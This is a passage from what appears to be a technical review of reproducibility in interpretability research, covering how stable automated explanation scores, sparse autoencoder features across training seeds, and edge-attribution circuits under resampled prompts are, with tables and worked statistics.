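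| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

The five averages differ by up to 0.65 and are in the same order on two unrelated language models. Average purity scores are also in the same order on both models. If the program had drawn texts independently for each feature, an average over more than 150 features would have a standard error of about 0.02, and the five averages would be nearly equal. Something about each draw must therefore have affected most features in the same way. The program may have reused the same seed for every feature, and so always picked the same positions in the list of top texts.

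The ICC that the paper uses for draws counts such a shared shift as disagreement, even if every feature keeps its rank. If we subtract each draw's average, the ICC for simulation would be about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, by a rough estimate from the published means and standard deviations. The features' ranks were therefore also unstable, and the near-zero values in the first table combine this instability with the shared shift.

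### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues' central claim is that pipeline choices cause more variance than SAE architecture does. They divided the variance with a random-effects model, which treats every source of variance as a sample. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 59 per cent of the variance and architecture for less than 7 per cent in the main text, but the figures in the appendix table are 50 and 2 per cent. Architecture has its largest share in detection on Apertus, at 11 per cent in the text and 15 per cent in the table. The pipeline's share is larger than architecture's in both sets of figures.

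The table's rows add up to about 100 per cent without including differences between features, so these are not shares of the total variance. The comparison also seems biased towards the pipeline. Corpus accounts for 38 per cent and draw for 50 per cent, although the variance of the average scores is sixteen times as large between draws as between corpora. The pipeline shares therefore probably include changes in single features, which the architecture share cannot include because features of different SAEs do not correspond to each other.

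Someone comparing two SAEs usually looks at their average scores. For simulation on Pythia, these averages had the following standard deviations:

| What changed | SD of the average scores |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.24 |
| Architecture | 0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.01 |

By this measure, architecture mattered more than anything except the draw. The Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.602 and the standard SAE 0.756, a difference of about five standard errors with 250 features each. However, there was only one SAE of each type, so a different training seed might change the result. The two also hardly differed on fuzzing. If a draw shifts all scores alike, using the same draws for both SAEs would remove much of its effect from the comparison.

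The experiments also leave out variation between scorers and between layers of the same model, because they used only Gemini Flash for scoring and one layer from each language model. Few combinations of conditions overlapped, so the data cannot show whether, for example, a particular explainer does badly only on code.

### Similar explanations with different scores

Van der Ben and colleagues found that comparing the explanations themselves does not work as a substitute for repeating the scoring, although it would take less compute. Across draws on Pythia, explanations of the same feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, but the simulation scores varied widely, with the algebra feature the clearest example.

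Like agreement between neuron labels, these similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. One Apertus feature received explanations about titles, the ends of phrases, passive constructions and assembly language in the four corpora, but their average similarity was 0.81, close to the average of 0.82 over all features in that experiment. A similarity above 0.8 therefore does not show that two explanations mean the same thing.

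### Evidence on scorers and prompts

Puri and colleagues tested how the choice of explainer model and its prompt affect scores, using about 1,000 features per test. One of their scores, clarity, measures whether texts written from a feature's description activate the feature more than random texts do. Clarity rose from 0.53 with no worked examples in the explainer's prompt to 0.61 with twenty. Changing the explainer from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o raised clarity from 0.50 to 0.61.

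They also compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, using their own descriptions and those on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The smaller SAE had higher clarity both times, at 0.57 against 0.46 with their own descriptions and 0.43 against 0.29 with Neuronpedia's. But if one paper had scored the larger SAE with their descriptions and another had scored the smaller SAE with Neuronpedia's, the larger one would have appeared better, at 0.46 against 0.43. This supports van der Ben and colleagues' warning about comparing scores across papers. It also shows that a ranking made within one pipeline can stay the same when the pipeline changes.

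Scores also depend on which model rates the texts. Puri and colleagues had several models rate texts from 0 to 2 and compared the ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 88.6 per cent of texts and Llama-3.1-8B on 82.8 per cent. GPT-4o rated 85 per cent of the texts 0, so a scorer that always answered 0 would agree with it on 85 per cent. On texts that GPT-4o rated 1, GPT-4o-mini agreed only 44.8 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 14.6 per cent. Purity excludes texts rated 1, so changing the scorer changes which texts are used to compute it.

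Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a similar effect for fuzzing on 500 features of GPT-2 small, an older language model. Stored runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 accuracy and those by Llama-3.1-70B averaged 0.812, where 0.5 is chance. These scores are far above the 0.51 to 0.57 in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, so their near-chance results don't apply to fuzzing in general.

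Chen's results also suggest that simulation can be much more stable. He kept each explanation fixed and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activation of every token for 49 features, first on short excerpts and then on longer passages from other texts. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. Agreement between halves of each set suggests that noise alone would limit this correlation to about 0.9. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, so here the overall level of the scores changed more clearly than the ranking of the features.

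Choosing between rival explanations of one feature was less reliable. When Chen split a set of texts in half, the top-scoring explanation differed between the halves for 25 to 31 per cent of the features, most of which had only two candidates. The model itself added very little noise. Scoring the same inputs again reproduced fewer than 10 per cent of Jev's token predictions exactly, but the old and new values had a correlation of at least 0.995. Repeating only the scorer's calls would therefore miss most of the variation.

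### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check to run before interpreting scores, along with a checklist for reporting them:

1. Choose one part of the pipeline to vary. The random draw is the default because it is the cheapest to repeat and often causes the most instability.
2. Run the evaluation several times, changing only that part. The paper's own experiment used five draws.
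3. Compute the ICC of each score. It passes at 0.5 or more.
4. Compute the top-*k* Jaccard lift for each pair of runs and average the results. It passes at 2 or more.
5. If a score fails either test, avoid comparing it across papers unless they share a standardised pipeline, or treat the comparison with caution.

The five draws on Pythia took 5,970 language-model calls and about six hours. None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model. Fuzzing came closest on both models and had the highest lift, although the paper calls it unreliable in every condition. A score can therefore do best on a check that varies only the draw and still do badly in other ways.

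The lift threshold is very low. With 250 features, two random top tens share 0.4 features on average. A lift of 2 corresponds to about 0.8, so top tens can pass while sharing fewer than one feature on average. Anyone who plans to study the ten best features should report how many of them recur.

An ICC of 0.5 is also modest, since half the variance is still noise. Averaging *n* independent draws raises it to

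*n* × ICC / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC)

Averaging three draws raises an ICC from 0.5 to 0.75. Detection scores on Pythia have an ICC of 0.18 and would need 14 draws to reach 0.75. Adding each score's within-feature standard deviation to the check would show whether a low ICC comes from noise or from features whose scores hardly differ.

A score can pass the repeatability check without measuring how good an explanation is. Neuronpedia's fuzzing test cuts most of the activating texts so that the token with the strongest activation is in the middle. Chen found that a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached an accuracy of 0.979 without reading any explanation, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in inactive texts were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880,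 no longer clearly ahead of the models. Such a rule gives the same answers every time, so it could pass any test of repeatability.

Scoring each feature with another feature's explanation is a useful extra test. In Chen's simulation experiment on the longer passages, this lowered the average score from 0.331 to 0.013, which is good evidence that the scorer was using the explanations.

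## Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds

All of these scores are computed for a fixed set of SAE features. When a researcher retrains the SAE from another seed, some features do not reappear, so their explanations and scores do not apply to the new SAE.

### Why retraining produces different features

Each feature of an SAE has two directions. The encoder direction determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation vector *h* of the model under study, and the decoder direction *d* is what the feature adds to the reconstruction *ĥ*:

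*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *z*(*i*) × *d*(*i*)

The sum runs over all features *i*, *z*(*i*) is how active feature *i* is, and *b* is a constant vector. Training brings *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping most of the *z*(*i*) at zero.

The order of the features doesn't affect this sum, so feature 312 of one SAE need not correspond to feature 312 of another. If the SAEs differed only in feature order, a program could reorder the features of one to match the other's.

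The larger problem is that many sets of directions reconstruct the activations almost equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that the training objective has many local optima, so a run's starting weights influence which one it reaches. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, gives the same reason for comparing three seeds.

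In theory, an SAE's solution can be unique. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem for activations that are exact sums of at most *k* features. If no two such sums coincide and the data contain enough combinations of features, any two perfect solutions are the same apart from order and scale. But its guarantee uses *k* × C(*F*, *k*)² samples for *F* features. With 16,384 features and only two active at a time, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ samples, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Real SAEs also never reconstruct activations perfectly.

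Two SAEs can also divide the same region of activation space differently. Suppose some activations fill a plane. One SAE covers it with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either SAE can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two of its features, but each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other SAE. Comparing features one at a time would therefore find no match.

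### Matching the features of two SAEs

To compare two SAEs, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity between their decoder directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. They then pair the features by one of two rules:

- **Nearest match** pairs each feature of SAE A with the most similar feature of SAE B. Several features of A can have the same partner.
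- **One-to-one match** uses every feature of B only once. A procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

Suppose autoencoder A has two features for days of the week and autoencoder B has only one, to which A's features have similarities of 0.95 and 0.80. Nearest matching matches both to the feature in B, while one-to-one matching has to match one of them to an unrelated feature. In practice the two rules mostly agree. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues replaced nearest with one-to-one matching, and the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

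A pair then counts as the same feature if its cosine similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a match, because the best of 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's activations, would reach only about 0.14. A stricter rule also compares encoder directions, because two features can add the same vector but respond to different texts.

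Cosine similarities between directions near the data can be too high if the activations have a large mean, because the directions share that offset. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered activations of the language model Pythia-160M. They found an average cosine similarity of 0.362 between cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 when they first subtracted the mean activation.

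Some papers use the absolute value of the cosine, which counts opposite directions as a match. This is questionable for SAEs whose features can only be positive, since opposite features push the activation in opposite directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses absolute values but reports three measures: the average highest similarity, the share of features above 0.7, and the share that also passes the encoder comparison. *PhysSAE* reports the share of matches above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so readers can see how much the result depends on the threshold.

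### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with about 33,000 features each on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. All nine processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if one-to-one matching paired it with the same feature in another SAE using either encoder or decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

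Two of these SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, shared 30 per cent. The shared percentage fell when the SAEs had more features or more features were active at once, and rose with longer training.

About 35 per cent of the features in a Pythia SAE appeared in none of the eight SAEs trained from other seeds. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in another run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3 per cent, would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore be much more reproducible than others.

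Features without a close match in another run were harder to explain on average, but some had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, though its similarity to the feature paired with it in another run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the model's features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends describing SAE features this way and reporting their stability across seeds.

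Published SAEs may not come from independent runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had matched features between SAEs for neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, and the shared seed probably contributed to that group's good results.

### Equal losses, different features

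In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) call their training runs robust to the seed, which seems to contradict these results. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with three objectives. Local SAEs reproduce the activations of one layer, end-to-end SAEs preserve the model's predictions, and the third type preserves both the predictions and the activations of later layers.

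In an appendix, Braun and colleagues compare two seeds for each of the three SAE types and call all three types robust. In the main text, they compare the features themselves, using each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature from the other seed. The local SAEs and the third type had similar features across the two seeds, but the features of the end-to-end SAEs were "quite different".

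End-to-end training is therefore robust in one comparison but not in the other. The appendix must be comparing overall training results, probably the metrics the paper uses elsewhere to judge SAEs: how much the language model's loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the original activations, how many features are active per token, and how many activate at all. SAEs with different sets of features can have the same results on these metrics.

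*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) shows that SAEs trained from different seeds can have nearly identical overall metrics but differ in many of their individual features. Li trained five SAEs with 6,144 features on layer 6 of DINOv2, an image model. All five failed to reproduce between 10.4 and 10.5 per cent of the variance, and each had between 552 and 554 features active at a time. But only 20 per cent of 2,560 matched feature pairs had a similarity above 0.7 in both their encoder and decoder directions.

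### How often each feature reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility for each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order and different starting weights. They then took one SAE as the anchor and counted in how many of the other 95 each of its features had a nearest match of at least 0.7:

reappearance probability ≈ SAEs with a match / 95

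The average was about 0.75. A feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and unstable if it did so in at most 5 per cent. 52.2 per cent of the features were stable and 9.8 per cent unstable. The remaining 38 per cent, a large group, were neither. Another table in the paper gives 44.7 and 8.0 per cent for what appears to be the same layer and size, so the exact shares are uncertain.

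Longer training reduced the unstable share only up to a point. It levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Stable features also contributed more to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random group of stable features and, separately, a group of unstable ones four times as large. The larger size compensates for unstable features being active on only 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. By these averages, the unstable group covered about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable group. Switching off the unstable group still changed the reconstruction only slightly and made GPT-2's predictions only a little worse, while switching off the stable group damaged both much more.

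The explanations of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of explanations of unstable features (for example, "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words") and 11.3 per cent of explanations of stable features. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent of explanations of unstable features and 32.0 per cent of those of stable features. GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable from the explanation alone in 88 of 100 cases.

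### Unstable features in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether the unstable features of different runs lie in the same region, as two different sets of directions can lie in the same plane. They computed the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions fills. In samples of equal size, unstable features filled about 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions, and stable ones about 80 per cent.

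Next they took the main dimensions of the unstable features in one SAE and found that these captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as that SAE's own main dimensions did. This comparison matters because 59 per cent of 768 is about 450 dimensions, and any fixed set of 450 would capture 59 per cent of a random direction's squared length. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one SAE worked about equally well on another.

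Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to show that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. They created data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always recovered the other 80, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. Nobody knows the correct features in a real language model, so this experiment doesn't prove that all unstable features arise this way.

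A control experiment repeated the training on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, although some of their automatic explanations still scored highly.

### How many retrainings one feature needs

Few researchers can train 96 SAEs, and a handful of runs shows little about a single feature. If a feature reappears in all *n* retrainings, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound for its reappearance probability *p* is the value at which this would happen 5 per cent of the time:

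*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Retrainings, all with a match | Lower bound for *p* |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

A feature that reappears in four of four retrainings could still be missing from half of all future runs. Establishing a lower bound of 0.95 on the reappearance rate takes 59 retrainings if the feature reappears in all of them, and 93 if it is missing from one.

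The bound is cautious because it ignores what is known about other features. Suppose half of all features have a 0.98 probability of reappearing in a retraining, another 40 per cent have a 0.60 probability, and the rest almost never reappear. About nine out of ten features that reappear in all four retrainings would then belong to the 0.98 group. This argument requires a measured distribution for a similar SAE. The bound doesn't, but the feature must be chosen before looking at the retrainings.

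### Average similarity and the share of matched features

Song and colleagues argue that papers should routinely report how consistent an SAE's features are. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average absolute cosine similarity of one-to-one partners:

PW-MCC = (1/*F*) Σ |cos(*a*(*i*), *b*(*i*))|

Here *b*(*i*) is the partner of direction *a*(*i*), and *F* is the number of features. TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active features at each token, reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. This figure is favourable because Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC over three runs.

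Features that were active more often matched better. The average similarity was 0.514 for features active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens in a million and 0.964 for the most frequent ones. Explanations of similar features also agreed more. A language model rated how alike the explanations of paired features were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.28 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58, but at most 4.12 for less similar pairs. Each average rating covers only 20 pairs.

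PW-MCC is an average similarity, not the percentage of features that match. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that 70 per cent of pairs are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.7, all features would match in the first case and 70 per cent in the second.

| Study | Model | Features per SAE | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
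| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder at least 0.7 | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 33,000 | Same | 42% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Nearest decoder direction, at least 0.7 | 0.75 average probability |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | One-to-one, no threshold | 0.80 average similarity |

The average reappearance probability is the average share of features that have a match in another run, so 0.75 and 30 per cent are the same kind of quantity. But they come from different language models, the Llama SAEs had eight times as many features, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap between the two figures.

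There is no simple way to correct for the number of features either. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased it from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable features fell from 21.9 to 8.8 per cent on layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2 to 46.8 per cent on layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### Similar directions with different effects

Researchers often remove a feature from a network to see what it does. Li tested whether removing the matching feature from another SAE changes the network's output in the same way. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original feature. Across three combinations of image model, layer and SAE size, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

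Similar directions were not enough. On layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed. One reason follows from the formula for the difference between what two features add at the layer itself, as a share of the original feature's squared contribution:

error = 1 + *r*² − 2 × *r* × *c* × *ρ*

Here *c* is the similarity of the decoder directions, *ρ* measures how well the features' activity agrees across tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the activity agrees perfectly, a decoder similarity of 0.7 gives an error of at least 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, which is twice Li's limit. Some pairs that meet the usual threshold therefore cannot replace each other.

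This formula takes much less computation than running the rest of the network, and it mispredicted the result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each combination. Li added this check after seeing the main results, but it also did well on new images and a new sample of features. It has not yet been tested on a language model.

### ReLU, TopK and ordered features

The type of SAE affects how reproducible its features are. A ReLU SAE sets negative responses to zero and has a penalty on total activity, while a TopK SAE enforces a fixed number of active features. Paulo and Belrose found more shared features between ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, even when about as many features were active. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues agree, and they also show the cost in explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

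| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

ReLU SAEs with 91 active features per token explain about as much variance as TopK SAEs with 32. The ReLU features are more stable, but explaining any one token involves almost three times as many of them. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, had fewer unstable features than TopK SAEs but explained slightly less variance.

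Song and colleagues found the opposite order, with TopK more consistent than ReLU. Many features in their ReLU SAEs were almost never active, which lowers the average consistency over all features. They also chose settings by PW-MCC, which may have favoured some types. Researchers comparing SAE types should therefore state how they treat inactive features and report the explained variance of each type.

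Another approach trains progressively longer prefixes of the feature list to reconstruct the activations on their own. This gives the features a fixed order, so they can't trade places freely between runs. The related HierarchicalTopK method trains one SAE to work with several different numbers of active features. It raised the share of stable features from 52.2 to 71.6 per cent but lowered explained variance by 1.6 percentage points.

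### Archetypal dictionaries

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 to make features more stable. The method first groups the activations into clusters. Each decoder direction must then be a weighted average of the cluster centres, though small deviations are allowed.

Brzozowski and Chung found that these SAEs were stable because of how they were initialised. Every run used the same cluster centres as its initial decoder directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training. To separate the effect of initialisation from that of the constraint, they initialised ordinary TopK SAEs the same way. In the table, distance is 1 minus the average similarity of one-to-one partners, so lower values mean greater stability.

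| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAEs with a shared start were more stable than the archetypal ones and reproduced more variance. When both types had random starts on Pythia-160M, the average distance to the nearest feature fell to about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs after 50 million tokens, but only to about 0.35 for archetypal ones. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one class of images and one layer of one language model, and did not try other settings, so the constraint might help elsewhere.

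Giving runs the same initialization is a legitimate way to get similar dictionaries, but their agreement is then not evidence that the data determine the features. Testing that requires runs with different initializations. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues vary the initialization but keep the order of the training data fixed, so their figures don't include variation from a new order or a new sample of text.

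### Pooling features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from the features of many runs:

1. Train several SAEs from different seeds and collect all their features.
2. Discard any feature with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the collection.
3. Estimate how often each remaining feature reappears, and keep the 16,384 most reproducible.
4. Train the resulting SAE briefly, for about 2 million tokens.

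The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and reproduced almost as much variance. A modest number of source SAEs was enough, though each requires a full training run.

On SAEBench, its autointerp score rose from 0.818 to 0.850 and its single-feature probing score from 0.656 to 0.673, while SCR fell from 0.269 to 0.258 and TPP from 0.107 to 0.090. Only the autointerp gain is clearly larger than scoring noise, judging by the standard deviations Chanin measured on another SAE.

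The brief training in step 4 made some of the selected features less reproducible again. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE needs some less stable directions to reconstruct the activations well.

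## Circuits found from resampled data

SAEs differ between runs because their training starts from random weights. Edge attribution, a common way to find circuits, involves no training, but the circuit it finds can still change when a researcher uses a different sample of prompts.

### How edge attribution finds a circuit

A language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. An edge is a connection through which one component reads another's output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and edge attribution selects a circuit from them in three steps:

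1. **Score each edge on each prompt.** The program swaps the edge's activation for the one it has on an altered prompt, and measures how much the model's output changes.
2. **Average the scores** of each edge over a dataset of prompts.
3. **Keep the edges with the highest averages.**

In the Greater-Than task, for example, the model reads "The siege lasted from 1673 to 16" and should continue with a number above 73. The altered prompt replaces 1673 with 1601, so almost any ending is correct. If swapping an edge's activation makes the model less likely to produce a correct year, the edge probably carries information about the 73.

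Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the exact effect of an edge on one prompt as

*S* = *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*, *M*(*x*))

Here *x* is the prompt, *x*′ the altered prompt and *M*(*x*) the edge's activation on *x*. *Y* measures the output, for example the probability of correct years minus the probability of wrong ones. If *Y* is 0.80 normally and 0.65 after the swap, the effect is −0.15. Many programs reverse the sign so that helpful edges have positive scores.

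Computing this exactly takes two passes through the model per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million passes for 100 prompts on GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates it from the gradient ∇*Y*, the rate at which *Y* changes with the edge's activation:

*S* ≈ (*M*(*x*′) − *M*(*x*)) · ∇*Y*

This is accurate only if *Y* changes at a nearly constant rate between the two activations. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the original and the altered prompt.

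None of these steps is random. Apart from rounding differences, the same prompts and settings give the same circuit every time, so researchers can't test the circuit's stability by rerunning the program and have to resample the prompts instead.

### How Méloux and colleagues tested stability

Méloux and colleagues used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. Besides Greater-Than, the tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence with the right name, and subject-verb agreement (SVA). They changed the following:

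- **Bootstrap.** They drew 100 datasets with replacement from the original prompts and found a circuit from each.
- **New datasets.** They generated new prompts of the same kind.
- **Paraphrases.** They reworded the prompts, except for SVA, whose prompts are very simple.
- **Settings.** They changed the estimation method, the way of averaging and the replacement activation.
- **Altered input.** They added random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5.

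They used the Jaccard index to compare the circuits' edges and also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

### Variation between prompts and uncertainty of the average

Exact edge scores on GPT-2 small had a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.5 across prompts, so their standard deviation was about half their mean. With EAP, the CV was often above 1. An edge's true effect therefore varies between prompts, and the EAP approximation makes the scores vary more.

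Even with this variation, the average becomes more precise as the number of prompts grows. An edge with a CV of 1 has a standard error of 10 per cent of its mean after 100 independent prompts and 1 per cent after 10,000.

Small errors in the averages still matter because of the cut-off in step 3. Suppose a circuit has room for only one of two edges, whose true averages are 0.102 and 0.098, and both have a CV of 1. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.010. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the weaker edge will have the higher measured average in about 39 per cent of datasets. With 10,000 prompts, this falls to about 0.2 per cent.

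If several edges are this close to the cut-off, the circuit can change considerably while every score changes only slightly. Replacing five edges in a 20-edge circuit lowers its Jaccard index with the original to 0.60.

### Bootstrap samples, new datasets and paraphrases

The average Jaccard index was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The table shows the eight task-model combinations for which Méloux and colleagues give results.

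| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
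| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The three averages do not cover the same combinations. Over the five combinations that include paraphrases, the bootstrap average falls to 0.43 and the average for new datasets to 0.75.

Méloux and colleagues take the higher agreement on new datasets and paraphrases as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to prompt changes. However, two bootstrap samples of *n* prompts should differ about as much as two new datasets of *n* prompts, because their averages have the same standard error. The large gap suggests something else differed, such as the number of prompts. The circuit errors suggest the same. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the average error was 0.66 with the bootstrap but 0.15 with new datasets. A fair comparison would use equally large datasets for both.

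### Small circuits and circuits of different sizes

Many of the circuits are very small. With seven combinations of settings, the IOI circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges. If two circuits of *k* edges share all but one edge, their Jaccard index is (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1), which is 0.90 for 20 edges, 0.71 for six and 0.50 for three.

Unequal sizes also limit the index, which cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. On IOI, one method found a circuit of 448 edges in Llama-3.2-1B, while the reference circuit had seven. Their index was 0.016, the maximum for these sizes, so the larger circuit must contain all seven reference edges. A report should therefore give the circuits' sizes and the number of shared edges as well as the index.

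The small circuits may also have little effect, leaving the output almost the same as on the altered prompt. Five of the IOI circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had the same error, 0.69, and their output probabilities differed from the full model's by the same amount to two digits. Circuits with so few edges in common would be unlikely to match this closely if each had a real effect on the output. If so, their instability is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour.

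### Changing the settings and the altered input

Méloux and colleagues compared seven Greater-Than circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the median circuit, which had 28 edges. They found this circuit using EAP-IG with summed scores, replacing each activation with its mean rather than its value on the altered prompt. The shared-edge counts in the table follow from the published circuit sizes and Jaccard indices.

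| What differed from the reference | Edges | Shared edges | Jaccard index | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation from the altered prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Same, with EAP instead of EAP-IG | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.821 |
| Separate mean for each token position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 0.848 |
| Activation from the altered prompt, median instead of sum | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.357 |

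All 16 edges of the circuit in the first row are also in the reference, so the new setting only made the circuit smaller. In the last row, seven of the circuit's ten edges are not in the reference, which is a real disagreement. The last row changes two settings at once, but comparing it with the first row shows that the median must account for those seven edges.

The strength of the noise also affected which edges counted as important. On GPT-2 small, the CV of the Jaccard index was highest at a strength of about 0.2. Unlike sampling error, the differences between noise strengths would remain with unlimited prompts, because an edge may matter under only one of two disturbances, small or large. Researchers therefore have to state how they altered the input when they make a claim about a circuit.

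### The proposed minimum of 0.8

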